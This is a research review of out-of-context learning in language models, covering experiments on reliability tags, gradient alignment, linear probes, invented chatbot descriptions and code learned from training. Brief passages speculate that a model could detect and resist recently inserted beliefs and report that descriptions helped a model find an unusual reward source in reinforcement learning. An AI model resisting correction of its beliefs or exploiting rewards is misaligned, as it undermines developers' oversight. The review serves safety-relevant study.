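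The reliable tag again had an advantage in the second stage. The effect was weak but statistically very clear over 50 runs, so it requires neither pretraining nor a large model. Since a far smaller network can show the effect when the task requires no outside knowledge, the threshold of 1 billion weights for famous people probably reflects how much information the Pythia models have about those people.

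Consistent definitions stopped making a difference in either stage when the researchers gave the model more than 12 training questions per alias. With that many questions, its accuracy on held-out questions reached 99%.

The arithmetic of the task suggests why. An alias's number must appear in every list with the answer "Yes". If the other seven numbers in each list are random, any particular wrong number has a 7 in 99 chance of being in one such list, and the expected number of wrong candidates that appear in all of three lists is

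99 × (7/99)³ ≈ 0.035.

A perfect reasoner could usually identify the number from three "Yes" lists, and the model already has six. The definition helps only because the model learns imperfectly from the questions. With more questions, the model learns the numbers well without the definitions, so training does little to make it connect the definitions to the numbers.

This would also explain the failure in the second stage. A network that starts from random weights has not yet learned to use definitions to answer questions, so it must learn this in the first stage. If the questions there are sufficient without the definitions, it never does, and defining a fresh alias has no effect on its answers. A pretrained model may be less fragile because its pretraining data included definitions. Still, the tag effect in this task requires enough questions to teach the model something, but not so many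 that the definitions become redundant.

### Grids of handwritten digits

The last test uses images instead of language. The researchers arranged images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, in three-by-three grids. Each grid of digits serves as an alias, and its entity is a hidden grid of nine letters, each A or B in the researchers' examples. For a definition, the network receives the digits with a tag, a pattern of black and white squares along the top, and must output all nine letters. For a question, it receives the digits with a border around one of them and must output the letter for that position.

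The network was ConvNeXt V2, a convolutional image model rather than a transformer, with 28.6 million weights. It trained on 120,000 batches of 128 examples, about 15 million in all, each with fresh handwriting, so it almost certainly never saw the same image twice. Only a tenth of the examples in groups with definitions were definitions. For every alias with training questions, the researchers left one position out of those questions to test whether the network had learned that position's letter from the definition.

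Aliases with the reliable tag again did much better than those with the unreliable tag, but only when there were about 50 or more pairs of alias and entity. The effect grew with the number of pairs. A network probably can't learn what a tag indicates from a handful of definitions, which would explain the minimum, but the researchers do not test this explanation.

This experiment differs from the one with aliases for people in two ways that weaken the parallel. The network was trained in a single stage, which makes the cause harder to isolate than two-stage training does. An image definition also contains the answer to every question about its alias, whereas "bgn Darwin" does not contain the word "scientist". To answer a question about a new grid, the network only has to reproduce one letter it has already learned to output, and does not have to combine it with another fact.

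The result shows that the tag effect can arise without words or a transformer. Krasheninnikov calls the image task "somewhat contrived", lists the effect's generality as an open question, and wonders whether it would occur even in random forests, which combine many decision trees and are trained without gradient updates.

### From these models to current ones

The newest model in these experiments, Llama 2, dates from 2023. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expect implicit meta-learning to become more prevalent as models and datasets grow, and the trend among the Pythia models is consistent with this. But they also name the toy datasets as a limitation and call for tests on the kind of data developers use. In their data, a source is one fixed string, every definition has the same form, and the model trains on each definition at least ten times. On the web, a source may be recognisable only from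 its style or subject, and it may be accurate about some things and wrong about others. The alias scores can't be used to estimate how much a current model would adjust to such a source. Larger models might adjust more or less than the ones tested. They store more information about the entities, which should make inconsistencies easier to detect, but pretraining also has a stronger influence on which sources they treat as reliable.

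A replication of the tag experiment on larger models from 2025 or 2026 may exist, but none is easy to find. The closest work is *Fresh in memory*, in which Krasheninnikov and colleagues reused the questions about famous people on models with up to 8 billion weights. It has no definitions or tags, so it cannot confirm or refute the effect. However, one version of its data would be better for a retest because it replaces the random strings with aliases such as "prickly cyan mouse" and the six question templates with 175 that are more natural.

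*Believe It or Not* (2025) cites the tag effect and reports a different experiment that is more relevant to realistic sources. It found no strong effect from changing the apparent credibility of the people and institutions in training documents.

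## Why a tag changes how much a model learns

When a model trains on "bgn Darwin" without any questions about bgn, the training loss doesn't reward it for later answering "scientist". Yet the model gives that answer more often if the definition began with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues discuss three possible reasons. One is gradient alignment, in which the first stage of training leaves the model with weights such that an update on a reliable definition also improves its answers. Another is selective retrieval, in which the model stores every definition but mostly uses the reliable ones. The third is that the model learns that the tags mean something like "is" and "is not". More than one of these could be true, because gradient alignment is about how training could produce the effect and selective retrieval is about how the weights could hold it.

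### How a step on a definition changes an answer

A gradient contains one number for each of the model's weights. Let g_def be the gradient of the loss on a definition, and g_q the gradient of the loss on a question about the same alias. A plain gradient step on the definition, with learning rate η, changes the weights from θ to

θ′ = θ − η g_def.

If the step is small, the loss on the question changes by roughly its own gradient times the change in the weights:

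L_q(θ′) − L_q(θ) ≈ g_q · (θ′ − θ) = −η (g_def · g_q).

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, training on the definition also lowers the loss on the question, which the model has not trained on.

Suppose a model has only two weights, the learning rate is 0.01 and the definition's gradient is (3, 4). If the question's gradient is (4, 3), the inner product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, so a training step on the definition lowers the loss on the question by about 0.24. If the question's gradient is (4, −3), the inner product is 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0, and the step has no first-order effect on the answer. In both cases the loss on the definition falls by about 0.01 × 25 = 0.25. Two definitions can therefore have identical training losses while only one of them affects the model's answers, which is the pattern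 in the alias experiment.

### What the measured gradients show

Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured these gradients in models that had trained only on first-stage data and so had never seen the second-stage aliases. They compared the gradient of each new definition with the gradients of the questions about its alias, using all the model's weights. They measured alignment by the inner product, the cosine (the inner product divided by the lengths of both gradients) and the squared distance between the gradients. A higher inner product or cosine means better alignment, as does a lower squared distance.

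The measures can disagree when the gradients differ in length. The table continues the two-weight example, with the definition's gradient doubled and then tripled.

| Definition gradient | Question gradient | Inner product | Change in question loss | Cosine | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (4, 3) | 24 | −0.24 | 0.96 | 2 |
| (3, 4) | (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| (6, 8) | (4, 3) | 48 | −0.48 | 0.96 | 29 |
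| (9, 12) | (4, 3) | 72 | −0.72 | 0.96 | 106 |

Doubling the definition's gradient doubles the inner product and raises the squared distance from 2 to 29, but the cosine stays the same because the direction has not changed. Tripling the original gradient raises the squared distance to 106, more than twice that of the pair with no alignment, although the step now improves the answer three times as much as the original step did.

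The real measurements were similarly mixed. Over ten runs, the inner product and the cosine were higher for definitions with the reliable tag, but the squared distance showed no difference, or possibly a small one in the wrong direction. The researchers attribute this to the reliable definitions having longer gradients, and the example shows why that could be right. The cosine is the most useful measure here because it shows that the reliable definitions' advantage doesn't come only from larger updates.

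The gradients of the questions also appear longer in the reliable group. This is harder to explain, because the questions contain no tag, the model had not trained on either group's aliases, and people were assigned to the groups at random. The difference may be due to chance. If so, chance may also have affected the other measures.

The measurements also explain less than they seem to. We already know that training on reliable definitions improves the answers more, which almost requires a larger inner product when gradient steps are small and plain. The new finding is that the difference exists before the second stage begins. The measurements do not show whether this difference is specific to the alias. The researchers compared each definition only with its own questions, because gradients for models with over a billion weights are so large that only a few fit in memory. If a reliable definition's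 gradient aligned equally well with questions about *other* aliases, the update might be improving question answering in general rather than linking bgn to Darwin.

### Why ordinary training might align gradients

A fuller explanation must include why the first stage would align some gradients more than others. Part of the reason may be that successive gradient steps already tend to align gradients slightly. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman worked this out in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2018), which studies simpler relatives of MAML, an algorithm designed for meta-learning.

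Suppose a model takes one step on batch 1 and then another on batch 2. By the second step the weights have moved, so the gradient for batch 2 is no longer g₂ but approximately g₂ − ηH₂g₁, where H₂ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on batch 2. The two steps together change the weights by

−η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁.

The first term is ordinary training on both batches. If each batch is equally likely to come first, the second term averages to (η²/2)(H₂g₁ + H₁g₂), which is η²/2 times the gradient of the inner product g₁ · g₂. The second term therefore moves the weights in the direction that increases this inner product. MAML produces terms of the same kind, but here they come from taking one ordinary step after another.

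Krasheninnikov and colleagues also rely on a 2021 result by Smith, Dherin and colleagues. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each small batch of examples, tends towards weights where the gradients of different batches vary little. This favours gradients that are small and point the same way. The strength of this tendency is inversely proportional to the batch size.

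On its own, this tendency would align the gradients of every definition with those of its questions, whatever its tag. The researchers suggest that the training loss counteracts this for unreliable definitions. Aligning "abc Socrates" with answers about a British king makes those answers harder to predict, whereas aligning "xyz Cleopatra" with answers that describe Cleopatra does little harm. The first stage would then align gradients mainly for reliable definitions, and the alignment would carry over to new definitions with the same tag.

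The squared distances fit this account poorly. Squared distance is the measure closest to the theory, because the variance that SGD tends to reduce equals half the average squared distance between pairs of gradients, but it is the one measure that did not favour the reliable tag. However, SGD could reduce the variance directly only for examples it trained on. Among the first-stage aliases, all three measures favoured the reliable tag, over five runs. That fits the theory but supports it only weakly, because the answers for the unreliable group describe the wrong person, so we would expect their gradients to conflict with the definitions anyway.

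The inner product of the raw gradients is also only an approximate guide to what an update does in most of the language-model experiments, because they used Adafactor, an adaptive optimiser that rescales the gradient before changing the weights. An extreme version of this rescaling might keep only the sign of each number, turning the definition gradient (3, 4) into (1, 1). With the question gradient (4, −3), the question's loss would then change by −0.01 × (4 − 3) = −0.01 rather than zero.

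The theory for SGD may not apply unchanged to adaptive optimisers. *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2026) analyses Adam, a common adaptive optimiser whose updates depend partly on a running memory of earlier gradients. In that analysis, the noise from small batches interacts with this memory, so the best memory settings depend on the batch size.

### What happens with larger batches

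If SGD's tendency to align gradients causes the tag effect, the effect should weaken as batches grow. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this by training Pythia-2.8B to convergence on all the data in a single stage, with different batch sizes. The gap between the tags shrank as batch size rose and effectively disappeared at about 16,000 documents per batch, nearly the whole dataset.

The theory predicts this, but the model's scores also fell on every group of aliases. A model that learns less from all definitions can show less of a difference between them. If its scores fell to the level of guessing, the gap would disappear whatever had caused it. The researchers accept that the result does not conclusively show that SGD's bias causes the effect.

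The smaller Pythia-1B gave similar results over five runs, and larger batches tended to weaken the effect. But the trend may have started to reverse at a batch size of 32, the small end of the range, where the theory predicts the strongest effect. A more informative test would train on the full dataset at once and add an explicit penalty on the variance of the gradients. If the gap between the tags returned, that would be much better evidence that this variance matters.

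### Training a model to learn more from one step

Researchers can also train models directly for this kind of transfer. In *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025) tried to make a gradient step on a text have the same effect as putting the text in the prompt.

They give a fixed copy of a model a passage and a question, and record its probabilities for the words of the answer. They then take the model they are training, make one gradient step on the passage, and ask the question without the passage. The training adjusts the weights from which the step began, so as to reduce

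KL( P_fixed(answer | passage, question) ‖ P_θ′(answer | question) ), where θ′ = θ − η ∇L_passage(θ).

KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Another term in the objective preserves the model's general ability to predict text. The loss after the step is approximately L_q − η(g_passage · g_q), so this kind of training directly rewards a larger inner product.

The model was Llama 3.2 1B, and one of the tests was SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages. The scores below come from a version that used the correct answers as targets instead of the fixed copy's predictions. The two versions gave very similar results.

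| How the model received the passage | Accuracy on SQuAD |
|---|---|
| One gradient step, without meta-training | 47.3% |
| One gradient step, after meta-training all the weights | 58.6% |
| One gradient step on a small set of added weights, after meta-training them | 72.0% |
| In the prompt | 87.7% |

Meta-training all the weights closed a little over a quarter of the gap between taking a gradient step on a passage and putting the passage in the prompt. Restricting both the meta-training and the step to a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA, worked better. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the restriction prevented overfitting. They also checked that the model had not simply become better at guessing SQuAD answers. Most of the improvement appeared only after the step on the passage, and a step on an unrelated passage lowered the scores.

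The most relevant result for the alias experiment is that a small change to the starting weights was enough. Meta-training only a rank-one change, the simplest kind of change to a weight matrix, gave 59.4%, about the same as changing all the weights. Because such a small change can alter how much a model learns from later text, it is more plausible that ordinary fine-tuning could happen to produce one, though this doesn't show that the first stage did.

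Deliberate meta-training also works only under narrow conditions. Models meta-trained on Wikipedia text and then fine-tuned on SQuAD scored 47.8% after a training step on a passage, barely above the original 47.3%. A model meta-trained to learn one passage at a time scored 39.6% when it had to learn 16 at once, below the 42.6% of a model without meta-training. Meta-training on 16 at once raised the score to only 46.6%. In the second stage of the alias experiment, the difference between the tags persists even though a single batch contains up to 256 definitions. This comparison is loose because the tag effect is only a modest difference between two groups, while Zhang and colleagues aimed to match the full benefit of a prompt.

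### Storing every definition but using only some

Selective retrieval explains the difference by how readily the model retrieves each definition when it answers. On this account, the model stores definitions with the two tags in slightly different ways, if only because the tags are different strings. During the first stage, it learns to retrieve the reliable definitions when answering questions, because they help, and not to retrieve the others. In the second stage, it stores each new definition alongside older ones with the same tag. It then retrieves "bgn Darwin" more readily than "qwe Curie", although it has stored both equally well.

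Selective retrieval would explain why the training losses are equal, and it would also produce the pattern in the gradients. If the model answers questions by drawing on the place where it stores reliable definitions, an update there will change its answers more than an update elsewhere. The gradient measurements therefore can't distinguish selective retrieval from a difference in how the model stores the information.

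Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this with linear probes. After a model had completed the first stage, they gave it questions about its aliases. They trained one probe to detect from the model's activations whether the alias had a definition in the training data, and another to identify which tag the definition had. Each probe used only one type of question, and all aliases were three tokens long. They tested each probe on aliases it had not been trained on, and guessing would be right half the time.

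Both probes failed when the definitions used the standard order of tag, alias and name, but succeeded when the model trained on definitions in the order alias, tag and name. The tag effect appears with both orders, so it does not seem to require a tag that a linear probe can recover.

The training loss may explain why the order matters. A model that trains on the alias followed by the tag must learn to predict the tag from the alias, so its activations for the alias should contain information about the tag. In the standard order, the tag comes first, so the model never has to predict it from the alias.

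A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. A failed probe is some evidence that the information is absent, but the model could also represent it in a form that a linear classifier can't read, or too faintly to detect with the available examples. The success with the other word order makes the failure stronger evidence, because it shows that the method can detect a tag in a similar model. However, the probes covered only first-stage aliases, and the main result concerns second-stage aliases.

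In the first stage, the tag also perfectly indicates whether a definition fits the answers. The failed probes are therefore equally strong evidence against the idea that the model works out, while answering, whether an alias had a trustworthy definition. In his 2024 post, Krasheninnikov calls selective retrieval "wrong / incomplete as stated".

In a revised version of this explanation, the model would always look for an answer where it stores reliable definitions and retrieve only noise if the alias has none there, so it would never need to identify the tag. The researchers consider this plausible, but it is unclear to them why the noise would not be detectable in the model's activations. The probe for whether an alias had a definition should have detected it.

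### Activations that record when training happened

Selective retrieval requires the model's activations to depend on how it learned about an alias. The experiments in *Fresh in memory* show that this can happen, although they concern the time of training, not tags. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained their model on the six sets of questions in turn, then averaged its activations for test questions about each set. In a suitable two-dimensional projection, the six averages lay on an almost straight line in the order of training. The lines from four separate runs were roughly parallel, even though the runs used different aliases and test questions. The researchers infer that this direction probably existed in the model before fine-tuning.

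A set's position along the line mostly reflects how recently the model trained on it. When the researchers trained the model again on one of the earlier sets, that set moved to the "most recent" end. But recency cannot be the whole explanation, because training on a set for 15 epochs instead of 5 also moved it further toward that end. And after another 30 epochs on all six sets mixed together, when every alias was equally recent, probes could still distinguish the earliest set from the latest with about 63% accuracy, down from over 90%.

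The researchers tested whether the probes were only detecting that the model was more confident about recent aliases. They matched early and late examples on six statistics of the activations, such as their size, and separately on seven statistics of the output, such as how evenly the model spread its probabilities. At most positions in the question, matching reduced the probes' accuracy no more than randomly discarding the same number of examples did.

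The signal is tied more to the alias than to individual documents. In one variant, the model saw every alias in both stages, but with different questions in each. Probes were only about 60% accurate at identifying which stage a question came from, and even that signal disappeared after mixed training.

A model can learn to report the signal. After further fine-tuning on the question "Which training stage is this alias from?", a model trained in two stages answered correctly for 79.8% of aliases left out of that fine-tuning. The researchers do not claim that models use the information without such training, but they speculate that a model might one day use it to detect and resist recently inserted beliefs.

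*Implicit capabilities of language models*, the thesis that brings the two lines of work together, concludes that models can "track and use" information about their own training. But each result supports only one part of this claim. Probes can read the time of training, which is evidence of tracking, but it is unknown whether models ordinarily use that information. The evidence of use is that the tag clearly affects what a model learns, though probes cannot read the tag afterwards when the word order is standard. This makes it more likely that the tag affects learning during the update itself and leaves no separate record for the model to use later.

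### Learning that a tag means "is not"

The most intuitive explanation is that the model learns what the tags mean. After the first stage, it might treat the reliable tag as "is" and the unreliable tag as "is not". The second stage would then amount to training on "bgn is Darwin" and "qwe isn't Curie", which would explain why the model associates bgn with Darwin more strongly than qwe with Curie.

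When Krasheninnikov and colleagues used the actual words as tags and skipped the first stage, "is" had an advantage only on naming questions. The random tags in the main experiment had also produced a gap on attribute questions. The first stage may add something that the meaning of the words does not, such as practice in using definitions to answer attribute questions. Or the attribute test may have been too insensitive to show a gap, because the model had never practised such questions about aliases and lucky guesses raise the scores for both kinds of statement.

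Two other results also suggest that a tag's meaning alone doesn't explain how much a model learns. Models did better on naming questions when the definitions had a new tag than when they had the reliable tag, which meaning alone would not lead us to expect. *Believe It or Not* also found that even explicit warnings that documents were false barely reduced a model's belief in plausible claims.

The explanation also has a logical gap. When a model trains on "qwe is not Curie", the loss still rewards it for predicting "Curie" at the end, as it would after "is". Krasheninnikov objects that even if the model knows what a tag means, that does not explain why it would change how it updates. He and his colleagues call the explanation insightful but doubt that anyone could have used it to predict the results.

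A single layer of a network shows how the gap might close. Suppose the layer turns a list of activations h into an output by multiplying it by a matrix of weights W. A plain gradient step on a definition changes W by −η δ h_defᵀ, where δ is the error signal and h_def the activations from which the model predicts the name. If the activations during a later question are h_q, the step has changed the output there by

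−η δ (h_def · h_q).

The effect on the answer depends on how similar the two sets of activations are. Suppose h_q is (1, 0), and h_def is (0.8, 0.6) after the reliable tag and (0.6, 0.8) after the unreliable one. Both versions of h_def have length 1, so with the same error signal, the step changes the output on the definition by the same amount. With the reliable tag, 80% of that change carries over to the question, compared with 60% with the unreliable one.

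In this example, a tag's meaning is its effect on the activations during training, and those activations determine how well the gradients align. The model would not need to recover the tag when answering, which fits the failed probes. The example shows only that such a mechanism is possible, because its numbers are invented and real networks have many layers. A direct test would compare a model's activations after each tag with its activations when it answers questions about the same alias.

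## Chatbot descriptions and the gap between reciting and acting

Answering a question about an alias takes a model only one or two words. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues ran a more demanding test of whether a model would carry out a task it had only read about. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as a statement that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German. No training document showed Pangolin answering a question. They gave the model Pangolin's name and a question in English, for example about the weather, and the model passed if it replied in German.

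Each of the seven chatbots had its own task. Aardvark, for instance, gave a country's international calling code, and Albatross answered questions incorrectly. The researchers put 100 questions to each chatbot and averaged the accuracy over all seven, so a model that performed one task perfectly and failed the rest would score 14%. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3-175B, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, scored 2%.

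### One sentence or 300

The researchers first described each chatbot in a single sentence and trained GPT-3-175B on 300 copies of that sentence for up to five epochs. The model scored at most 6% and did better after one epoch than after five. The researchers attribute even this small gain to noise in the automatic grading of one task.

They then replaced the copies with paraphrases. ChatGPT produced 300 paraphrases of each description from five handwritten versions, some in quite a different style ("Want German? Talk to Pangolin"). The researchers checked by hand that none contained an example of the task. After one epoch of training on these paraphrases, GPT-3-175B scored 17%.

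The researchers also added demonstrations, or examples of a chatbot doing its task, for three chatbots that were not in the test. A model could learn from these that descriptions predict behaviour without seeing any of the tested tasks. With paraphrased descriptions and 50 demonstrations for each of these three chatbots, the score rose to 37%. With repeated sentences instead of paraphrases, it was about 0% despite the demonstrations. In this experiment, paraphrasing was therefore necessary and sufficient for some success, while demonstrations helped only when combined with it.

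| Fine-tuning data | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-3-175B | 2% |
| One sentence per chatbot, repeated | GPT-3-175B | At most 6% |
| Repeated sentences and demonstrations of other chatbots | GPT-3-175B | About 0% |
| 300 paraphrases per chatbot | GPT-3-175B | 17% |
| 300 paraphrases and demonstrations of other chatbots | GPT-3-175B | 37% |
| The same, with the chatbot's name in a second document | LLaMA-13B (best model) | 9% |

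It is still unclear why paraphrases matter so much. In his 2023 talk, Evans suggested that a model doesn't really internalise a fact unless it sees the parts in more than one order, and some paraphrases do mention German before Pangolin. But the test goes from the chatbot's name to its task, and "Pangolin answers in German" already has that order. A model trained on one sentence may instead be able to use the fact only in similar wording. This would fit Jang and colleagues' results on capitals, and rewording also matters for invented biographies.

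### A stricter test than the aliases

The 17% comes from a stricter test than the alias experiment. In the alias experiment, the model first trained on questions about other aliases, most of which had definitions, so it could learn that definitions help to predict answers and what the answers look like. Without demonstrations, the chatbot data contains no examples of anyone acting on a description, so fine-tuning does not reward the model for connecting descriptions with actions. The test prompt is also in a format the model was not fine-tuned on.

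In other respects, the chatbot descriptions are easier to learn from than the alias definitions. The model is trained on 300 wordings of each description, but only one of each alias definition. The chatbots' tasks are also familiar from pretraining, as Berglund and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-3-175B had already seen plenty of German, so it only had to learn when to use it.

### Which chatbots the models could imitate

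The averages conceal large differences between tasks. This table shows the accuracy of four GPT-3 models after training on paraphrases and demonstrations.

| Chatbot | Task | 0.4 billion weights | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Reply "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 60% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Raccoon | Give the opposite of an adjective | 0% | 0% | 40% | 70% |
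| Aardvark | Give a country's calling code | 0% | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| Narwhal | Say whether a text is positive or negative | 10% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Kakapo | Pick out the name in a text | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Pangolin | Answer in German | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Albatross | Answer incorrectly | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Quokka's description contains the exact reply, so a model can pass by repeating part of what it read, which is closer to reciting than to acting. Excluding Quokka, the four models average about 2%, 2%, 18% and 25%, from smallest to largest, so the two smallest could hardly act on descriptions at all.

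Quokka may also account for much of the 17% that GPT-3-175B scored without demonstrations, since a perfect score on that task alone would contribute 14 percentage points. We can't tell from the task-by-task scores, which are for the version with demonstrations. The 17% is good evidence that descriptions alone can change a model's output, but weaker evidence that the model could act on a range of descriptions.

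Pangolin, the paper's main example, scored zero with this prompt, even in the largest model. GPT-3-175B averaged 19% when the test looked like Python code and 42% when it matched the format of the demonstrations. That format encourages the model to write down a thought first, so the higher score may include some reasoning in context. With the standard prompt, the researchers read ten answers per task and found none in which the model recited the description before answering. Adding a solved example from another chatbot to the Python prompt reduced the score from 19% to 5%.

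### Reciting is easier

To test recall, the researchers asked models what each chatbot does, using 50 prompts that were not in the training data. With enough training data, even the smallest models reached nearly the best possible score, though larger models needed less data. A small model could therefore answer a new question about Pangolin by describing it as a chatbot that answers in German, and still answer in English when it was supposed to act as Pangolin.

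Part of this gap comes from the grading. The recall test checked for keywords, so a model could pass by mentioning German, whereas the acting test required the whole behaviour. Small models are also worse at the tasks themselves. A model that can't produce Zimbabwe's calling code will fail to act as Aardvark even if it has learned the description well.

The researchers therefore also measured accuracy with the description in the prompt, which was consistently higher than accuracy from training alone and also rose with model size. In his talk, Evans said that after roughly allowing for that rise, the ability to act on descriptions from training "does not improve very much with scale". Much of the improvement in the table probably reflects larger models being better at the tasks. The two LLaMA models show little improvement, averaging about 22% with 7 billion weights and 23% with 13 billion.

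Two further checks suggest the results don't depend on the details of the data. Larger GPT-3 models again did better than smaller ones on a different set of ten tasks, which the researchers selected automatically. Mixing the descriptions with ordinary web text reduced accuracy only modestly, even when web text made up 80% of the data.

### Joining two documents

In a harder version, the prompt described the chatbot instead of naming it, for example as "Latent's AI assistant", where Latent is an invented company. Some training documents stated that Latent had released Pangolin, and others that Pangolin answers in German, but none mentioned both Latent and German. The model had to combine the two facts without writing out any intermediate steps.

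The best score was 9%, from LLaMA-13B. Nearly all of the GPT-3 models' successes came from answering in German, which they did for most questions under one prompt. Berglund and colleagues argue that only out-of-context reasoning can explain this, because the prompt doesn't mention German or Pangolin. Their argument is persuasive for the German task, but success on one task under one prompt doesn't show a general ability to combine documents. Evans wrote in 2026 that GPT-3 is much weaker than recent models at combining facts this way, so the 9% is not a good estimate for current models.

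### Two news outlets that disagree

Berglund and colleagues also ran their own test of whether models favour reliable sources. They used two invented news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, in place of the alias experiment's random tags. The outlets gave conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots. For 40 of these chatbots, the data also included an unsourced description that matched one of the outlets' descriptions. The other 20 had only the two conflicting descriptions, and the researchers asked the model which task each of these 20 chatbots performs.

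When the descriptions without a source agreed with TechNews for 100%, 90%, 75% and 50% of the 40 chatbots, the model gave the TechNews answer for the other 20 with a frequency of 0.98, 1.00, 0.92 and 0.60, respectively. The result at 75% is the most informative, because a model that chose between the outlets in proportion to their records would have scored 0.75. This model mostly went with the more accurate outlet instead. At 50%, the outlets are equally accurate, so we would expect about 0.50. The slightly higher score might reflect a preference unrelated to accuracy, such as an association between chatbots and technology news.

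This experiment tests only whether the model can recall and state a chatbot's task. Early attempts to make it perform the task described by the better source were inconclusive. The model also had direct practice for the test. It had seen 40 descriptions without a source, most of which repeated TechNews, and the test asked for the same kind of description for 20 more chatbots. In the second stage of the alias experiment, by contrast, the model had to absorb new definitions to different degrees without seeing any questions about them.

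In a final experiment, Berglund and colleagues found that descriptions of a chatbot could help a model discover an unusual source of reward during reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward.

### When descriptions conflict with examples

None of the tested chatbots had training examples that contradicted their descriptions, but real training data often contains such conflicts. *Tell, don't show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023) gives the example of a model writing a London weather report for 2050. The model could copy the temperatures in past reports, or it could give higher ones because its training data also includes papers on climate change.

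In their first experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 24 examples in which an assistant gives advice about broken objects but refuses to advise on injured body parts. They also included descriptions of how an assistant should handle requests about four body parts and four objects that were absent from the examples. The descriptions said to help with two of the body parts and two of the objects, and to refuse to help with the rest. Each description came in 200 paraphrases.

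They measured how far the descriptions moved the model's probabilities. If *A* is giving advice and *B* is refusing, the effect of the descriptions is

*s* × ( log [p_with(*A*) / p_with(*B*)] − log [p_without(*A*) / p_without(*B*)] ).

Here p_with comes from a model trained on both examples and descriptions, and p_without from a model trained on the examples alone. The factor *s* is +1 if the descriptions favour *A* and −1 if they favour *B*, so a positive result means the model moved in the direction described. This measure can detect a shift too small to change the model's usual answer, which an accuracy score would miss.

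Over 20 runs, the average effect was 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.36. Meinke and Evans compare this to an increase in the probability of giving advice from 1% to 3%, but their formula gives an increase to about 1.8%. At either probability, the assistant would refuse nearly every time.

A second experiment used short profiles of teachers and compared models of several sizes. In the examples, 80% of teachers from European countries were men and 80% of those from African countries were women, or the reverse. The descriptions covered countries absent from the examples, for instance stating that nearly all teachers in Italy are women. For GPT-3-175B, the effect was 0.52, enough to raise the probability of a female teacher from 20% to about 30%. A model that followed the descriptions completely would show an effect of 3.6, raising the probability to roughly 90%.

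Meinke and Evans had half the paraphrases say that almost all teachers were women and half that almost none were men, so that words for both sexes appeared about equally often. This guarded against the possibility that the model had seen "Italy" near "female" and simply repeated the association. They also changed the wording in several ways.

| Version | GPT-3, 0.4 billion weights | GPT-3, 175 billion | Llama 2, 7 billion | Llama 2, 13 billion |
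|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.31 | 0.52 | 1.46 | 0.99 |
| Prompt names the capital instead of the country | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Descriptions name only cities, prompt names the country | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Descriptions avoid "male" and "female" | 0.02 | 0.35 | 1.06 | 0.37 |

The effect was usually smaller in these versions but always positive, and nearly all the results in the full set were statistically significant. Word matching can't explain why a description of teachers in Italy affects a prompt about Rome, so the model must have used something it had learned about how Rome and Italy are related.

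The effect grew surprisingly little with model size. It rose from 0.31 in the smallest GPT-3 model to 0.52 in the largest, which has over 400 times as many weights. Llama 2 7B showed a much larger effect than GPT-3-175B, so differences in pretraining or fine-tuning probably mattered more than size. Meinke and Evans concluded in 2023 that there was no current cause for concern, but recommended continued monitoring.

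Descriptions of unusually sunny or rainy months shifted GPT-3-175B's weather reports by 0.34, enough to move the probability of rain from 20% to 26%. But when the examples alternated between sunny and rainy years, descriptions of particular years had no measurable effect over four runs.

### Practice before or after reading

Meinke and Evans could not tell whether the model works out what a description implies during training and stores the conclusion, or retrieves the description and works it out when it answers. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) ran a relevant experiment with tasks that no model could have met in pretraining. They generated short Python functions with invented names, trained models on the code, and asked for each function's output on a given number without showing the code again.

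Training only on the code, or only on practice with other functions, gave very low accuracy. Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, reached 37% when it trained first on 100 functions with worked examples and then on the code of 100 new ones. This order resembles the two stages of the alias experiment. After the first stage, seeing a function's code once per epoch taught the model about as much as up to 100 examples of that function. Varying the wording of the prompts that accompanied the code was again essential. Models were more accurate when they wrote out the intermediate steps, but less accurate than when the code was in the prompt.

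The opposite order also worked. Cook and colleagues trained models on the code of all the functions first, then on worked examples for half of them. The models could then run the other half too. Because this practice came after the code, it cannot have changed how the models absorbed the code. It must have made the stored information easier to use. Gradient alignment, in which earlier training makes a later update more effective, therefore can't fully explain how models come to act on what they read. The opposite order was less effective for a second kind of task, writing sentences that follow an invented grammar, and on familiar programming problems it did no better than practice alone.

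### Recognising a chatbot from its behaviour

All these tests go from a description to behaviour. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested the other direction. Abduction means inferring the best explanation for an observation. Here, the model observed behaviour and had to infer which chatbot would behave that way.

The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers describing three invented chatbots. Pangolin and Albatross came from Berglund and colleagues, although Albatross was changed to answer only "yes" or "no", always wrongly. The third, Axolotl, used words that begin with vowels. The researchers then gave the model a conversation in which its earlier replies fitted one chatbot, and asked for that chatbot's name and behavior.

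After one or more replies in German, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, and chose the next most common name less than 1% of the time. It called itself Pangolin 49% of the time without any earlier replies, so the German replies raised the rate by at least 35 points. It failed to identify Albatross and Axolotl, and was less likely to call itself Axolotl after replies full of vowels than before. GPT-4o mini failed on all three. Both models were better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot, perhaps because the behaviour is visible in the conversation, while the name must come from training.

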